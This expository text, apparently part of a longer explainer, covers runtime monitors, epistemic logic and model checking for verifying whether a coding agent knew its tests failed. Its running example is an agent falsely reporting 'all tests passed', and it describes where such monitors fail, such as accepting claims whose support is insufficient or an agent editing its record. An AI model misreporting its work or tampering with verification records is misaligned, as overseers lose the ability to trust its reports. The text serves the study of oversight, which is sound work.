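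### Checking a report as the agent makes it

A runtime verifier checks a system as it runs, so it can flag a false report before anyone relies on it. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes monitors that return "true" if they know that a property holds, "false" if they know that it doesn't, and "?" otherwise.

A monitor for this duty has to establish what the agent knew. If it receives only the agent's tool calls and messages, it can't tell whether line 2,310 reached the context or the scaffold cut it, so its verdict on the report is "?". If it also receives the complete context, it has all the information the agent had at that boundary, but to decide whether K failed is true there, it still needs a description of which runs are possible.

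A developer can also check the scaffold in advance. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, express a requirement from the theory of fault diagnosis. With P for "now or at some earlier moment", it would read as follows for the coding agent:

G (fail → F≤D K P fail)

This means whenever a test fails, the agent knows within D steps that a test has failed. The scaffold in the example doesn't meet the requirement for any value of D, because an agent that never opens the log may never receive anything that distinguishes a failed run from a clean one. A scaffold that always adds the number of failures to the context would meet it for a small D. The formula assumes perfect recall, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will still have the number after compaction.

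He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, built a verifier that checks what a statement rests on. A language model, which they call the Interpreter, sorts each message into operations such as observing, supporting or revising a claim. Ordinary software then updates a map of which claims depend on which others and whether each claim still stands. To check a new statement, the verifier starts from the record of that claim and follows its dependencies. The statement is grounded only if every claim it reaches is in good standing:

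Dep\*(c) ⊆ S,

where Dep\*(c) contains the claim c and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, and S contains the claims that still stand. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the map, and the check needs no further calls to a language model.

In the test example, suppose the Interpreter records that "all tests passed" rests on two observations: the first 100 lines contain no failure, and the output ends with "240 passed". The verifier would accept this false report because both observations still stand, and it doesn't check whether they are sufficient. If the agent later opened the log and the map marked "all tests passed" as abandoned, the verifier would reject a repeat of the claim. It could also list every conclusion that depended on the claim, such as "this version is ready to release".

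This makes the verifier better suited to finding claims that have lost their support than claims that never had enough. The experiments by He and colleagues mostly concern the first kind of claim. On a test in which new facts replace old ones, the verifier raised accuracy on simple questions from 0.46–0.95, depending on the model, to 0.94–0.98. In that comparison, the verifier received structured updates from the benchmark, but it still did better than ordinary retrieval when GPT-4o had to extract the updates from raw text.

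He and colleagues assume that an attacker may choose the statement but can't alter the conversation record or the map. A developer would have to make sure the agent can't edit the record or the map either.

### The cost of checking every possible run

A monitor checks one run at a time. Model checking determines whether every possible run of a system follows a rule, which takes a lot of computation when the rule is about knowledge. Bollig and colleagues study formulas in which nested knowledge operators all refer to the same agent. The duty and the permission meet this restriction because each has only one knowledge operator.

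Bollig and colleagues prove that model checking for these formulas is EXPSPACE-complete under perfect recall. In the worst case, any method needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The result holds even with one agent, one knowledge operator and no time limits such as D.

The difficulty comes from combining knowledge with operators for the past. Similar formulas that refer only to the future can be checked with polynomial memory. With past operators, two runs that match the agent's observations may be in the same state now but differ in whether a test failed earlier, so the checker has to track both possibilities. It does this by storing pairs of states, one from the system and one from an automaton that tracks the temporal parts of the formula.

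As a rough illustration, a formula with k such parts may need 2ᵏ automaton states. If the system has n states, a set of pairs can take up to

n × 2ᵏ bits

to store. For n = 1,000, this is about a million bits when k is 10 and about a trillion when k is 30.

The developer's rules are short, so n is the larger problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. The developer would therefore have to check a simplified model of the agent. For example, a model might record only whether a test has failed, whether the log contains the failure, and whether the context does, which gives at most eight states. Checking it could show whether a scaffold always passes failures on. But Bollig warns that simplified models may include impossible runs, which can make the results misleading.

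Checking the network directly is hard. Most language models use a type of network called a transformer, and He and colleagues cite a proof that even deciding whether a simplified transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete.

Rules about what one agent knows of another's knowledge are even harder to check. Without a limit on how often formulas switch between agents, no fixed number of repeated exponentials bounds the computation needed. Finkbeiner and Siber show that model checking remains decidable for systems with finitely many states, even if formulas also describe what would have happened under other circumstances. An algorithm will therefore always reach an answer, but it may take too long to be useful.

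Checking a single report can take much less work. A verifier can show that the agent didn't know from its context that all tests had passed by finding one possible run with the same context and a failure in the missing lines. To show that the agent did know, the verifier must rule out every such run, which in practice means showing that the test runner records every failure and that the scaffold never cuts those records out.
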